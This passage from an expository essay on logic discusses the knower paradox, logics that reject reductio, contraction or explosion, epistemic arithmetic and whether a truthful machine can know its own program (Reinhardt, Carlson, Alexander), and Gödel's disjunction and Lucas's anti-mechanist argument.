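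We now add an operator Δ that means "the machine knows the sentence that this one encodes". In the example, Δ(1 + 1 = 2) means that the machine knows there are infinitely many primes. Δ attaches to a sentence, just as "not" does, so it is an operator by the usual definition. But if Δ obeys factivity and closure, and the machine knows a tautology, the contradiction follows as before. Without these assumptions, Grim's system is consistent if Q is.

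One could reply that Δ is really a predicate, because it uses "1 + 1 = 2" only as a label. Grim anticipates this objection and answers that, if so, the difference between operators and predicates cannot be simply that operators attach to sentences and predicates to names. He also acknowledges that an ordinary operator, which applies to the sentence actually written after it, stays consistent even in his extended system. His result is therefore not a problem for the K of S4.

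A knowledge predicate can also avoid the paradox. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that a predicate avoids the contradiction if its axioms apply only to sentences that an operator could also express. More recently, Johannes Stern has recovered many modal principles for predicates by restricting how the names of sentences work. Both approaches limit which sentences about its own knowledge a machine can form or apply the axioms to, so it is this limit, rather than the grammar of "knows", that prevents the paradox. An operator has this limit built in, unless the machine also knows the index of its own program.

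## Whether a different logic removes the paradox

The solutions so far either give up a principle about knowledge or limit which sentences a machine can form. One can also keep the principles and the knower sentence D but change the logic used to reason from them.

### The logical steps in the contradiction

Factivity turns D ↔ K(¬D) into D → ¬D. From this we conclude ¬D, infer that the machine knows ¬D, and so get D. De Vos and colleagues justify the step from D → ¬D to ¬D by propositional logic alone, so a change of logic can block it. Three classical principles matter here:

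- *Reductio:* if D implies its own negation, then ¬D.
- *Contraction:* using one assumption twice counts as using it once. Reductio needs this, because it uses D once to get ¬D and again to contradict it. If we write ¬D as D → ⊥, the step goes from D → (D → ⊥) to D → ⊥.
- *Explosion:* a contradiction implies everything. From D we get "D or 0 = S0", and ¬D then leaves 0 = S0.

The machine reaches both D and ¬D without explosion. Explosion then puts every other sentence on its list.

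### Why intuitionistic logic does not help

Every step of the paradox is valid in intuitionistic logic, even though intuitionists reject excluded middle as a general law. For them, ¬D means that any proof of D would yield a contradiction. Given D → ¬D, a proof of D would also yield a refutation of D, and the two together are a contradiction, so ¬D follows. Intuitionists do reject the step from ¬D → D to D, but the paradox does not use it.

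Nor can they declare D an exception to excluded middle. ¬(D ∨ ¬D) implies both ¬D and ¬¬D, so it is itself contradictory.

*Heyting arithmetic*, or HA, has the axioms of PA but uses intuitionistic logic. The diagonal lemma needs only substitution and calculation, so it holds in HA, and Montague's contradiction arises there too. The proof of Löb's theorem uses only implications that intuitionists accept, so HA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Saitou and Noguchi note that the provability logic of HA contains iGL, the intuitionistic version of GL.

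It also contains principles that fail for PA. In the 1970s Daniel Leivant showed that HA proves

□(A ∨ B) → □(□A ∨ B).

If PA proved this too, we could take A to be the consistency of PA and B its negation. PA proves A ∨ B by excluded middle, so it would also prove "PA proves its own consistency, or PA is inconsistent". PA can also prove the second incompleteness theorem, by which the first alternative implies the second. PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which is false.

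A simpler principle, □(A ∨ B) → (□A ∨ □B), is true of HA, because whenever HA proves a disjunction, it proves one of the disjuncts. But John Myhill and Harvey Friedman showed that HA cannot prove this principle about itself in general.

The full provability logic of HA remained unknown for about fifty years, according to *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023). Mojtahedi's *On Provability Logic of HA* (2022) gives a system for it and shows that a program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of that system. The system adds □A → □B to iGL for certain pairs A and B. Roughly, a pair qualifies if, within a certain technical class, every formula that implies A in iGL also implies B. In September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi still described the result as announced in a preprint.

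### Logics without excluded middle for paradoxical sentences

Jerzak starts from the logic K3, in which a sentence has the value 1, ½ or 0. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. An inference is valid if the conclusion has value 1 whenever all the premises do. When φ has value ½, φ ∨ ¬φ also has value ½, so excluded middle fails.

Jerzak combines K3 with a truth predicate that Kripke constructed in 1975. The construction starts with no sentences in the predicate's extension, adds those that come out true, and repeats this until nothing changes. True(⌜φ⌝) then always has the same value as φ. The liar sentence never enters the extension and keeps the value ½. Jerzak defines knowing a sentence as knowing that it is true, and interprets knowledge using possible worlds. K(φ) has the lowest value that φ has at any accessible world, and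 every world is accessible from itself.

D has value ½ at every world. If D had value 1 at some world, K(¬D) would too, so ¬D would have value 1 there and D would have value 0, a contradiction. So D never has value 1. If D had value 0 at some world, then ¬D would have value 0 at an accessible world, and D would have value 1 there, which we have just ruled out.

In K3, the usual definition of "if φ, then ψ" as ¬φ ∨ ψ is too weak to state factivity, since even "if D, then D" has value ½. Jerzak therefore uses a conditional from Hartry Field, which gets its value in stages. At each stage after the first, φ → ψ receives 1 if φ's value at the previous stage was no higher than ψ's, and 0 otherwise. If the value never settles, the conditional ends with ½.

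A fixed table of values would be simpler, but it brings paradox back. Suppose φ → ψ has value 1 when the value of φ is no higher than that of ψ, 0 when φ has value 1 and ψ has value 0, and ½ otherwise. Let E be the sentence "if E is true, then if E is true, 0 = S0". If E has value 1, the table gives it 0, and if E has value ½ or 0, the table gives it 1, so no value works. In Field's construction, the value of E keeps changing, and E ends with ½.

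With Field's conditional, D and ¬D both have value ½, so D → ¬D has value 1. The step from D → ¬D to ¬D is therefore invalid, because it leads from value 1 to value ½. The machine never obtains ¬D and so never comes to know it. Factivity and knowledge of factivity both hold for every sentence, and knowledge is closed under the rules of the new logic. Jerzak's models also rule out any other derivation of a contradiction, since the rules preserve the value 1 and 0 = S0 has value 0.

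### Logics that tolerate contradictions

Priest's *logic of paradox*, LP, uses the same values and tables for "not", "and" and "or" as K3, but it counts both ½ and 1 as acceptable. A sentence with value ½ is both true and false. Excluded middle therefore holds, so D or ¬D must hold. Since each leads to ¬D, the step to ¬D also holds.

JC Beall and Graham Priest accept the rest of the derivation too. Santos (2017) explains in *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability and the Knower Paradox* that they consider such a sentence both known and not known. In LP this does not put 0 = S0 on the list, because explosion fails when "D or 0 = S0" and ¬D are both acceptable but 0 = S0 is not.

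LP must also restrict reductio. The contradiction D ∧ ¬D now follows from every assumption, so if deriving a contradiction from an assumption were enough to refute it, we could refute every sentence.

Giving up explosion is not enough if the logic has a strong conditional. Take a sentence C with C ↔ (K(C) → 0 = S0), a version of Curry's sentence for knowledge:

1. Suppose K(C). Factivity gives C, which is equivalent to K(C) → 0 = S0.
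2. Using K(C) again, we get 0 = S0.
3. Therefore K(C) → 0 = S0, which gives C.
4. Since we have proved C, necessitation gives K(C), and 0 = S0 follows.

This argument uses neither negation nor explosion. LP's own conditional, ¬φ ∨ ψ, does not support the argument because modus ponens fails for it. If φ has value ½ and ψ has value 0, both φ and ¬φ ∨ ψ are acceptable but ψ is not. Anyone who adds a conditional with modus ponens to LP must block the argument at another step.

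Critics object that LP makes negation too weak, since someone who asserts ¬φ may still agree with φ. Priest replies by distinguishing asserting a negation from rejecting a sentence, which one can do by other means, such as shaking one's head. Elia Zardini also objects, on the principle that whoever accepts a sentence should reject the claim that they do not know it. Beall and Priest accept the knower sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that nobody knows it, so by this principle they should also reject the knower sentence.

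Santos replies that people accept many things without considering whether they know them. This does not address someone who has just proved the sentence and has considered whether they know it. In that case, he argues, anyone who thinks knowledge can be inconsistent has reason to deny the principle. The reply keeps the view coherent but gives no reason to adopt it.

### Logics without contraction

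Without contraction, each use of an assumption requires a separate copy of it. Assuming D gives K(¬D), and factivity then gives ¬D. To reach a contradiction we need D again, so we have shown only that *two* copies of D lead to ⊥, which is D → (D → ⊥). We cannot shorten this to D → ⊥, so ¬D does not follow and the machine does not come to know it.

The same restriction stops the argument about C, which uses K(C) in steps 1 and 2. The restriction need not apply to theorems, since one can prove a theorem again whenever one needs it.

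Field's conditional also lacks contraction. If it had contraction, Curry's argument would work for the truth predicate in Jerzak's theory. Jerzak's models show that his theory is consistent, but a logic without contraction needs its own consistency proof, because blocking two arguments does not rule out others.

### Jerzak's case and the question of independent reasons

Jerzak argues that the knower and the liar should have a common solution. Factivity corresponds to the inference from "φ is true" to φ, while closure and knowledge of factivity together serve the same purpose as the reverse inference. Classical logicians must restrict one of the two inferences for truth and then decide again what to restrict for knowledge and for necessity, whereas changing the logic deals with all three at once.

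He finds the case strongest in ordinary language, where self-reference needs no code numbers. His example is a starred sentence: "You don't know the first starred sentence on the page you're reading." The reader understands every word of it, so it is hard to escape the paradox by claiming that the reader knows the sentence is true but not what it states. Someone can be in that position after trusting a physicist who says that quarks are spin-1/2 particles.

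Jerzak is less confident about arithmetic. An instance of factivity there looks like "if the machine knows sentence number 587, then some number equals 0". To recognise this as a truth about knowledge, a person must know which sentence has number 587, and people rarely do such calculations. An ideal reasoner could do them, but Jerzak's models describe a knower who knows every arithmetical truth. No machine knows them all, because no program lists exactly those truths. A machine could list theorems of his theory without contradiction, but K in those theorems would describe the ideal knower, not the machine's own list.

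Haack's requirement of an independent reason is also hard to meet. Kripke's construction offers one for truth, because the liar's truth depends only on itself and no other fact settles it. Knowledge seems different, because if nothing gives a person knowledge of a sentence, she does not know it. Jerzak can reply that knowledge requires truth and so inherits its indeterminacy. This reply should persuade someone who has already changed logic because of the liar, but it gives others little reason to change.

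The objection is stronger for a machine. If K(x) means "x is in W_e", then D is a sentence of pure arithmetic. Jerzak gives every such sentence the value 1 or 0, so the step to ¬D is valid after all. So one of the principles about knowledge must be false of the machine.

Beall and Priest also use the knower to answer Frederic Fitch's argument against the claim that every truth is knowable. If q is an unknown truth and every truth is knowable, then someone could know "q, and nobody knows q". They would then know q, and by factivity nobody would know it. Classical logicians can conclude from this contradiction that some truths are unknowable. Beall and Priest reply that knowledge can be inconsistent, and they cite the knower as independent evidence. Because their reply relies on the knower, Fitch's argument gives them no separate reason for their view of it. Santos objects that the knower is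 one odd sentence, whereas their reply to Fitch requires that knowledge could be inconsistent about every unknown truth, such as an unmeasured distance between two towns.

One can also separate knowledge from truth without changing the logic. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) states the factivity of knowledge with a truth predicate, so knowing ¬D implies only that "¬D" is true. Inferring ¬D itself requires a further principle about truth, which one can restrict.

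### What a reasoning machine would lose

Jerzak keeps classical logic for pure arithmetic, so a machine that uses his logic still proves every theorem of PA, including those that need induction, such as x + y = y + x. Outside arithmetic, the machine may use reductio only on sentences that have the value 1 or 0. No program can list exactly those sentences. For any arithmetical sentence A, "D or A" has value 1 if A is true and ½ if A is false, so a program that listed the sentences with value 1 or 0 could be used to list all arithmetical truths, which is impossible.

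In LP, the machine cannot use modus ponens to infer ψ from φ and ¬φ ∨ ψ, and a user who finds ¬φ on its list cannot conclude that φ is not on the list. In a logic without contraction, the machine cannot derive from φ a conjunction "φ and φ" whose two halves it can both use.

Some proofs by induction also fail. To show that every line of a proof is true, one usually assumes that all earlier lines are true and shows that the next line is too. Suppose that the next line, ψ, comes from φ and "if φ, then ψ" by modus ponens, and that the proof contains sentences about knowledge. Each logic blocks a different part of the argument:

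- In Jerzak's logic, the machine can infer that ψ is true from the truth of the earlier lines, but it cannot always turn this inference into the conditional that the induction axiom requires. Replacing the axiom with a rule that needs only the inference would recover some cases.
- In LP, with "if" as ¬φ ∨ ψ, the earlier lines can be true while ψ is not.
- Without contraction, the machine needs the assumption about earlier lines twice, once for φ and once for the conditional.

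### What comes from logic and what from arithmetic

The knower paradox arises in intuitionistic logic as well as classical logic, so it does not depend on excluded middle. The derivation uses reductio and contraction, which both logics accept. Without them, a knowledge predicate may be able to keep both factivity and necessitation, and Jerzak's models show one way to do this.

The limits on what a machine can list do not depend on its logic in the way the paradox does. A machine that reasons in K3, in LP or without contraction still has a program that produces its list, and no program lists all the arithmetical truths without also listing falsehoods. If the machine keeps classical or intuitionistic logic for pure arithmetic, the second incompleteness theorem also applies to it. It might consistently list the sentence "whatever I know is true", but it could not prove that 0 = S0 will never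 appear on its list.

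## Whether a machine can know its own program

When knowledge is an operator, a machine can consistently know that whatever it knows is true. But the machine is also a program with an index. If it knew this index, it could state in pure arithmetic which sentences it knows, which would bring back the self-reference that the operator had kept out. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt showed that a truthful machine of this kind cannot know which program it is. He conjectured that it can still know that it is some program.

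### Epistemic arithmetic

Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed the formal setting for this question, *epistemic arithmetic*, or EA. Its language is the language of PA with the operator K, and its axioms are:

- the axioms of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain K
- Kφ for every logically valid φ
- distribution, factivity and positive introspection for K
- Kφ, whenever φ is one of the axioms above

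Because of the last item, the machine knows every axiom, including factivity. EA proves nothing about numbers that PA doesn't, because erasing every K turns an EA proof into a PA proof. EA also has uses apart from machines. *In Defense of Epistemic Arithmetic* (Horsten 1998) defends it as a way to formalise intuitionistic arithmetic and to state Church's Thesis, which identifies calculation by rule with computation by a program. The paper responds to objections by Allen Hazen and Craig Smorynski.

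In EA, K can also apply to a formula with a free variable. For example, Kφ(x) is true of the number 5 if the machine knows the sentence formed by replacing x with the numeral for 5. The order of K and "there is" therefore matters. Let φ(x) be "x = 0 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, or x = 1 and it is false". The machine knows that some number satisfies φ, so K∃xφ(x) is true. But ∃xKφ(x) is true only if the machine knows of a particular number that it satisfies φ, which would require settling the conjecture.

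### Which program, or some program

Two claims that a machine might make about itself differ in the same way. Each is a schema, with one instance for every formula φ that has no free variable other than x.

| Schema | In words | Consistent with EA? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e) | Some program lists exactly the numbers for which I know φ. | Yes |
| K∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e) | I know that some program does this. | Yes |
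| ∃e K∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e) | There is a program that I know does this. | No |

The middle row is Reinhardt's *strong mechanistic thesis*, "I know that I am some program". The last row is *Reinhardt's schema*, a formal version of "I know which program I am".

Each instance of Reinhardt's schema concerns a single formula, and a machine that knows its own program knows every instance. Alexander gives the example where φ is the formula "program x runs forever". The machine can write a second program that runs its own program and prints the number x whenever the sentence "program x runs forever" appears in the output. The machine then knows an index for the set of numbers that satisfy Kφ. Refuting one instance of the schema is therefore enough to show that a machine cannot know its own program.

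### The refutation

Aldini, Fano and Graziani (2015), in *A note on knowing machines*, give a short version of Reinhardt's argument. Let φ(x) be x ∉ W_x, which means that program x never lists its own number. Suppose that the schema holds for this formula, so that there is a number e for which line 1 is true:

1. K∀x(K(x ∉ W_x) ↔ x ∈ W_e).
2. Put e in place of x, and write A for e ∉ W_e. Then K(KA ↔ ¬A).
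3. K(KA → A), by knowledge of factivity.
4. The machine can deduce A from what it knows in lines 2 and 3. If A were false, KA would hold by line 2, and A would then be true by line 3. So KA, by distribution.
5. By factivity, KA gives A. Also by factivity, line 2 gives KA ↔ ¬A, and KA then gives ¬A. This is a contradiction.

Only line 3 uses the machine's knowledge of its own factivity. Line 5 uses the fact that the machine is factive, which the machine need not know. Without line 3, there is no contradiction, but we can still argue from the machine's factivity that A is true, meaning that program e never lists e, and that the machine cannot know A.

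Alexander proves the same result with a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ⌜G⌝ ∉ W_e. He also points out that Reinhardt's argument used knowledge of factivity without listing it as a separate assumption, because Reinhardt's axioms included a general rule that the machine knows each axiom.

Alexander's proof works for every number e. A machine with the axioms of EA becomes inconsistent once it accepts that its index is e, whether or not e is correct, so telling the machine its index would not help.

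The contradiction needs both directions of the equivalence between Kφ and ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e. A machine that knows its own factivity can know that it knows everything a particular program lists, for example when the program lists only the axioms of PA. It can also know that a particular program lists everything it knows, since one program lists every sentence. It can therefore know lower and upper bounds on its own knowledge, but it cannot know that any single program gives both.

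### How a known index changes the operator

For any machine that lists what it knows, there is an index e for which Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e is true for every φ. These equivalences cause problems only when the machine knows them, because the machine can then replace Kφ with ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e inside another K, which makes the operator behave like a predicate.

Let Ψ be a true sentence that PA cannot prove, such as Goodstein's theorem. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) shows that if K is an operator, a consistent machine can know the axioms of PA and also know ¬KΨ, "I do not know Goodstein's theorem". To prove that the machine never comes to know Ψ, Alexander takes a number system in which the axioms of PA hold and Ψ is false, and reads K there as "it is true that". The machine's axioms are all true under this reading but Ψ is false, so Ψ does not follow from them.

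A consistent machine that knows its own index cannot know ¬KΨ for any sentence Ψ. For this machine, ¬KΨ is equivalent to the arithmetical statement that Ψ is not on its list, and by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine cannot prove any such statement.

The strong mechanistic thesis avoids the refutation because it gives the machine no particular number to work with. The machine can reason: "Some program lists exactly the numbers x for which I know that x ∉ W_x. Let e be its index. Then e ∉ W_e, and I do not know that e ∉ W_e." To reach a contradiction, the machine would have to know e ∉ W_e for some particular e. But it has derived this only on the assumption that e is the right index, and there is no number for which it knows the assumption to be true. It can conclude only

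∃x(x ∉ W_x ∧ ¬K(x ∉ W_x)).

The machine therefore knows that it is incomplete. Some program never lists its own number, but the machine does not know that the program never does.

### Carlson's theorem

In *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000), Timothy Carlson proved that the strong mechanistic thesis is consistent with EA. He showed that EA with the thesis added describes an actual truthful machine. If we read Kφ as "φ follows from these axioms", then all the axioms are true.

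Most of the axioms are easy to check under this reading. Distribution holds because the consequences of the axioms are closed under deduction. The strong mechanistic thesis holds because a program can list those consequences. Factivity is harder to check because it now means that whatever follows from the axioms is true. We can be sure of this only if the axioms are true, and factivity is one of them. Even the instance K(1 = 0) → 1 = 0 implies that the axioms are consistent.

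Carlson avoided this circle by attaching a time to every K, so that K^αφ means "φ is known after time α". The times are *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, …, then ω·2, and later ω·ω. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so proofs by induction work for them.

After time α, the machine knows whatever follows from the axioms that mention only times before α. Positive introspection becomes K^αφ → K^βK^αφ, where β is later than α, because a sentence that mentions α is not available until after α. Factivity becomes K^αφ → φ. It is true if the axioms that mention only times before α are true, which the earlier steps of the induction establish.

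The machine in the theorem has a single K without times, so Carlson also had to remove the times. He did this by proving that knowledge *collapses* at certain times. Let ε₀ be the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. If φ mentions only times before ε₀·n, the machine knows φ after time ε₀·n exactly when it knows φ after time ε₀·(n + 1). The machine learns nothing new about the earlier times in between, so Carlson could erase the times without changing what it knows. The proof uses induction up to ε₀·ω and results Carlson had published in 1999 on the structure of the ordinals.

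### A weaker theorem with an easier proof

Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, proves a weaker version using induction only up to ω·ω. In his version knowledge collapses at multiples of ω, for a reason that does not need Carlson's results about the ordinals:

1. Suppose that φ mentions only times before ω·n and follows from the axioms with times attached.
2. The proof of φ uses finitely many axioms, so it mentions finitely many times. Some of these may be ω·n or later.
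3. Infinitely many ordinals lie below ω·n but after all the earlier times in the proof. We can move the late times into this gap without changing their order.
4. The theory contains every version of an axiom that keeps its times in the same order. The altered proof is therefore still a proof of φ, and it mentions only times before ω·n.

This simpler method requires a machine that knows less about its own knowledge. Positive introspection is no longer an axiom, and the machine knows only those instances of distribution, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), in which K is nested no more deeply in φ than in ψ. Alexander's method gives later times to sentences with deeper nesting, so the other instances would require the machine to know a conclusion before it knew one of the premises. Those instances are still true of the machine, but it does not have to know them. Alexander also adds a technical axiom, *assigned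 validity*, which consists of valid formulas with numerals in place of their free variables.

The machine still knows that it is truthful and that it is some program. Alexander proves this for a class of theories whose axioms stay true, in a certain technical sense, however one extends the theory. Adding knowledge of factivity to such a theory leaves the machine truthful. The strong mechanistic thesis belongs to this class, provided that a program can still list the extended theory.

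### Alexander's machine that knows its own code

If the machine need not know its own factivity, it can satisfy Reinhardt's schema. For each number n, Alexander defines a set of axioms Σ(n):

1. Kφ for every valid φ, distribution and positive introspection.
2. The axioms of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain K.
3. ∀x(Kφ ↔ ⟨x, ⌜φ⌝⟩ ∈ W_n), for every formula φ with no free variable other than x. Here ⟨x, ⌜φ⌝⟩ is a single number that encodes the pair. The axiom means that the machine knows φ for a number x exactly when program n lists the pair of x and φ.
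4. Assigned validity.
5. Kφ, whenever φ is an axiom under any of these five items.

Factivity is not on the list. Item 3 is false for most numbers n, because program n is unrelated to these axioms. But by the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n lists the pair (m, φ) exactly when φ(m) follows from Σ(n), and Alexander chooses this n.

He then reads the arithmetical signs in the usual way, and reads Kφ as "φ follows from Σ(n)". Every axiom is true under this reading:

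- *Knowledge of valid formulas* holds because assigned validity puts the required sentences in Σ(n).
- *Distribution* holds because consequences are closed under deduction.
- *Positive introspection* takes a little more work. If φ follows from Σ(n), it follows from finitely many axioms σ₁, …, σₖ. The machine knows the implication from these axioms to φ, because it is valid. By item 5, Σ(n) also contains Kσ₁, …, Kσₖ. Distribution then gives Kφ, so Kφ follows from Σ(n) too, and KKφ is true.
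- *The axioms of PA* hold because the numbers are the ordinary ones. This includes induction for formulas that contain K.
- *Item 3* holds because of the choice of n. The machine knows φ(m) exactly when φ(m) follows from Σ(n), which is exactly when program n lists the pair of m and φ.
- *Assigned validity* holds because valid formulas are true.
- *Item 5* holds because every axiom follows from Σ(n).

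Factivity now follows without a circular argument. If the machine knows φ, then φ follows from Σ(n), and the axioms in Σ(n) are all true, so φ is true. Carlson had to prove factivity while checking it as one of the axioms, but Alexander can prove it after checking all the axioms, because factivity is not among them.

By items 3 and 5, the machine knows that its list comes from program n. The refutation of Reinhardt's schema therefore implies that the machine does not know its own factivity. Since it knows its own index, K is equivalent to an arithmetical predicate that meets the derivability conditions. By Löb's theorem, the machine can therefore know Kφ → φ only when it already knows φ, and it does not know that it is consistent.

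PA is already a machine of this kind if we read K as Prov. PA can identify the program that searches for proofs in PA, and it proves that this program lists exactly the provable sentences. So it is not surprising that a truthful machine can know its own code. Alexander's construction is more flexible because K is a new operator, not an abbreviation for Prov. *Fast-collapsing theories* states that one can teach a machine its own code starting from any theory whose axioms stay true of the machine no matter what else it learns. Factivity is not such an axiom, because it becomes false as soon as the machine learns a falsehood.

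*The Rule of Global Necessitation* describes the same machine by restricting necessitation. Alexander divides axioms into *global* ones, which the machine trusts, and *local* ones, which are true but which the machine may not know. Necessitation applies only to sentences proved without local axioms. If factivity is local and the other axioms are global, a machine can consistently know its own code. The provability logic GLS has the same structure. Alexander also uses the restriction to show that a knowledge *predicate* can obey S4 in arithmetic without contradiction if factivity is local.

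### Machines that know about each other

Knowledge of code and knowledge of factivity can also conflict when they concern different machines. Suppose machines M and N each know both programs, and each knows the other to be factive. Then M knows K_Nφ → φ for every φ, where K_Nφ means that N knows φ. N knows M's program, so it can check that this sentence is on M's list. Since N knows M is factive, it concludes K_Nφ → φ. N now knows both its own factivity and its own program, which leads to the contradiction in Reinhardt's argument.

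To rule out such circles, one can put the machines in an order and let each know the factivity only of those below it. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies infinite families of machines M₀, M₁, M₂, … with orders that a program can list. The order need not be the usual order of the numbers. It is *well-founded* if no machine has an infinite series of machines below it, each lower than the last. For every well-founded order, there are two kinds of truthful family:

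| Each machine knows | Codes first | Factivity first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact code | Of every machine, including itself | Of the machines below it |
| Factivity | Of the machines below it | Of itself and the machines below it |
| That a machine has some code | Of every machine | Of every machine |

The proof for the "codes first" family uses the recursion theorem once, to find a single number n from which all the machines' codes can be read. It then works upwards through the order, showing that each machine's axioms are true. These axioms mention the factivity only of lower machines, which the proof has already established. In the "factivity first" family, each machine also knows its own factivity, so this argument would be circular. Alexander therefore extends Carlson's method of attaching times to knowledge.

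In an order that is not well-founded, there may be no lowest machine from which to start. M₀ might know the factivity of M₁, M₁ might know the factivity of M₂, and so on forever. Alexander shows that neither kind of family exists for such an order if the language has a predicate for the ordinals that programs can describe and the machines know some basic facts about those ordinals. Without that predicate, both kinds exist for some orders that are not well-founded.

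He proves this last result indirectly, without producing an example. If families existed only for well-founded orders, then "this order has such a family" would define well-foundedness using only arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic. No such definition is possible, so some order that is not well-founded must also have a family. The exact condition for a family to exist therefore lies somewhere between well-foundedness, which is sufficient, and the absence of circles of trust, which is necessary.

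### A claimed exception

Aldini, Fano and Graziani, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, claim that both kinds of self-knowledge can coexist in a special case. They start from Alexander's result that Reinhardt's schema is consistent with EA without knowledge of factivity. Let φ(x) be "program x returns 1 when given its own number". The schema supplies an index e, and putting e in place of x gives

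K(Kφ(e) ↔ e ∈ W_e).

They treat "e is in W_e" as equivalent to "program e returns 1 when given e", which is φ(e). The machine therefore knows Kφ(e) ↔ φ(e), and so knows Kφ(e) → φ(e), an instance of factivity. They call this a limited form of knowledge of factivity, but they also make a broader claim, that a machine that knows which universal program it is (one that can run any other program) also knows that its knowledge is factive.

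The formal result is much narrower than this summary. It gives the machine one instance of factivity, for Henkin's sentence φ(e), which is equivalent to the claim that the machine knows it. The machine knows φ(e) by Löb's theorem, and any machine that knows a sentence ψ also knows Kψ → ψ, because the conditional follows from ψ. The machine knows K(0 = 0) → 0 = 0 for the same reason. The special case therefore does not weaken Alexander's dichotomy.

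Even this instance depends on how one writes the program. The equivalence between e ∈ W_e and φ(e) requires program e to return 1 for exactly the numbers in W_e. A different program could identify the same set by halting on exactly its members, but return 0 whenever it halts. The machine could then prove that φ(e) is false, so knowing Kφ(e) → φ(e) would mean knowing ¬Kφ(e). A machine that knew this would know its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent machine that knows its own code.

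## Gödel's disjunction and the arguments against mechanism

A truthful machine can know that it is some program, but if it also knows that whatever it knows is true, it cannot know which program it is. Human mathematicians may be in the same position. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued from his incompleteness theorems that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls this claim *Gödel's disjunction* and reconstructs the reasoning behind it.

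### The reasoning behind the disjunction

Gödel's claim is about *absolutely provable* sentences, which an idealised human mathematician could prove in principle by any method that gives mathematical certainty. This notion is not tied to a particular set of axioms. For example, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, can prove it. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and Gödel thought mathematicians can always move up to a higher system in this way.

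In this debate, *mechanism* is the thesis that some program lists exactly the absolutely provable arithmetical sentences. It concerns only which sentences the mind can prove, not how it proves them or whether a machine could have emotions.

The argument for the disjunction assumes that every absolutely provable sentence is true, and that every arithmetical sentence is either true or false:

1. Suppose that mechanism is correct, so that some program lists exactly the absolutely provable sentences of arithmetic.
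2. Everything on the list is true. But no program lists exactly the truths of arithmetic, so some true sentence φ is missing.
3. Since φ is missing, it is not absolutely provable. Its negation is false, so that is not absolutely provable either.
4. Therefore φ is *absolutely undecidable*, meaning that no human mind could ever prove or refute it.

One such φ is the statement that the list is consistent. Gödel stated the conclusion in terms of Diophantine problems, which are about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations.

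Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact" and thought both alternatives count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable sentences, mathematics seems not to be a human creation, because a creator would know everything about what he created. This last inference is doubtful, since people can invent the rules of a game without knowing everything that follows from them.

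Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that there are no absolutely undecidable sentences, but he did not claim to have proved either view. *Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts* (Kostić and Vujošević, 2024) describes him as sharing Kant's belief that mathematical knowledge can grow indefinitely. Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that solving the "intensional paradoxes", which include the knower paradox, would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

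### Lucas's argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed that the incompleteness theorems already prove this. His argument has three premises:

1. If I am a machine, there is a formal system F that proves exactly what I can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G.
3. I can see that G is true.

It follows that I can prove something F cannot, so I am not a machine.

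The usual reply is that I can see that G is true only if I know that F is consistent. Otherwise, I know only that if F is consistent, then G is true. Stern points out in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* that F can prove this conditional too, so knowing it does not distinguish me from F.

Koellner shows how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent. Georg Kreisel proved that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, is equivalent to the claim that every number passes a certain mechanical test. Let F be PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. If the hypothesis is true, all of F's axioms are true, so F is consistent. If it is false, some number fails the test, and because the test is mechanical, PA can prove that the number fails, so F is inconsistent. Anyone who could tell whether F is consistent could therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis.

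Lucas could answer that an idealised mathematician would be able to tell whether any given system is consistent. But the same ability would settle every claim that all numbers pass a mechanical test, including "program n never halts". The mathematician could then tell whether any given program halts, which no machine can do. If Lucas assumes that the human mind has this ability, he is already assuming that it is not a machine, which is what he set out to prove.

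*Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner, 2020) discusses several other replies. Putnam objected that the program describing a human mind might be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, in which case nobody could verify that it is consistent. This is a good objection to an argument about actual people, but it doesn't apply to an idealised mathematician with unlimited time. Kreisel pointed out that evidence for consistency need not be a mathematical proof. Buechner argues that a machine might also be able to use such evidence, so it would not distinguish minds from machines.

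### Being a machine without knowing which

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf concluded that the incompleteness theorems allow a person to be a machine, as long as the person does not know which one. Gödel had already noticed this possibility in 1951, when he said that a finite rule might produce all the axioms that people find evident, but that people could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct.

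Suppose someone gives a mathematician the program that lists exactly what she can prove. She can run it and agree with each theorem as it appears, but she cannot prove that all its theorems are true. If she could, she could also prove that the program is consistent, which is a sentence the program does not list. Gödel told Wang that if such a program exists, either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. Similarly, Alexander's machines can know their own code or their own factivity, but not both.

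Lucas's reasoning therefore shows only that I cannot know, of any particular program, both that it is sound and that it lists everything I can prove. His reasoning does not rule out the existence of such a program.

### The disjunction in epistemic arithmetic

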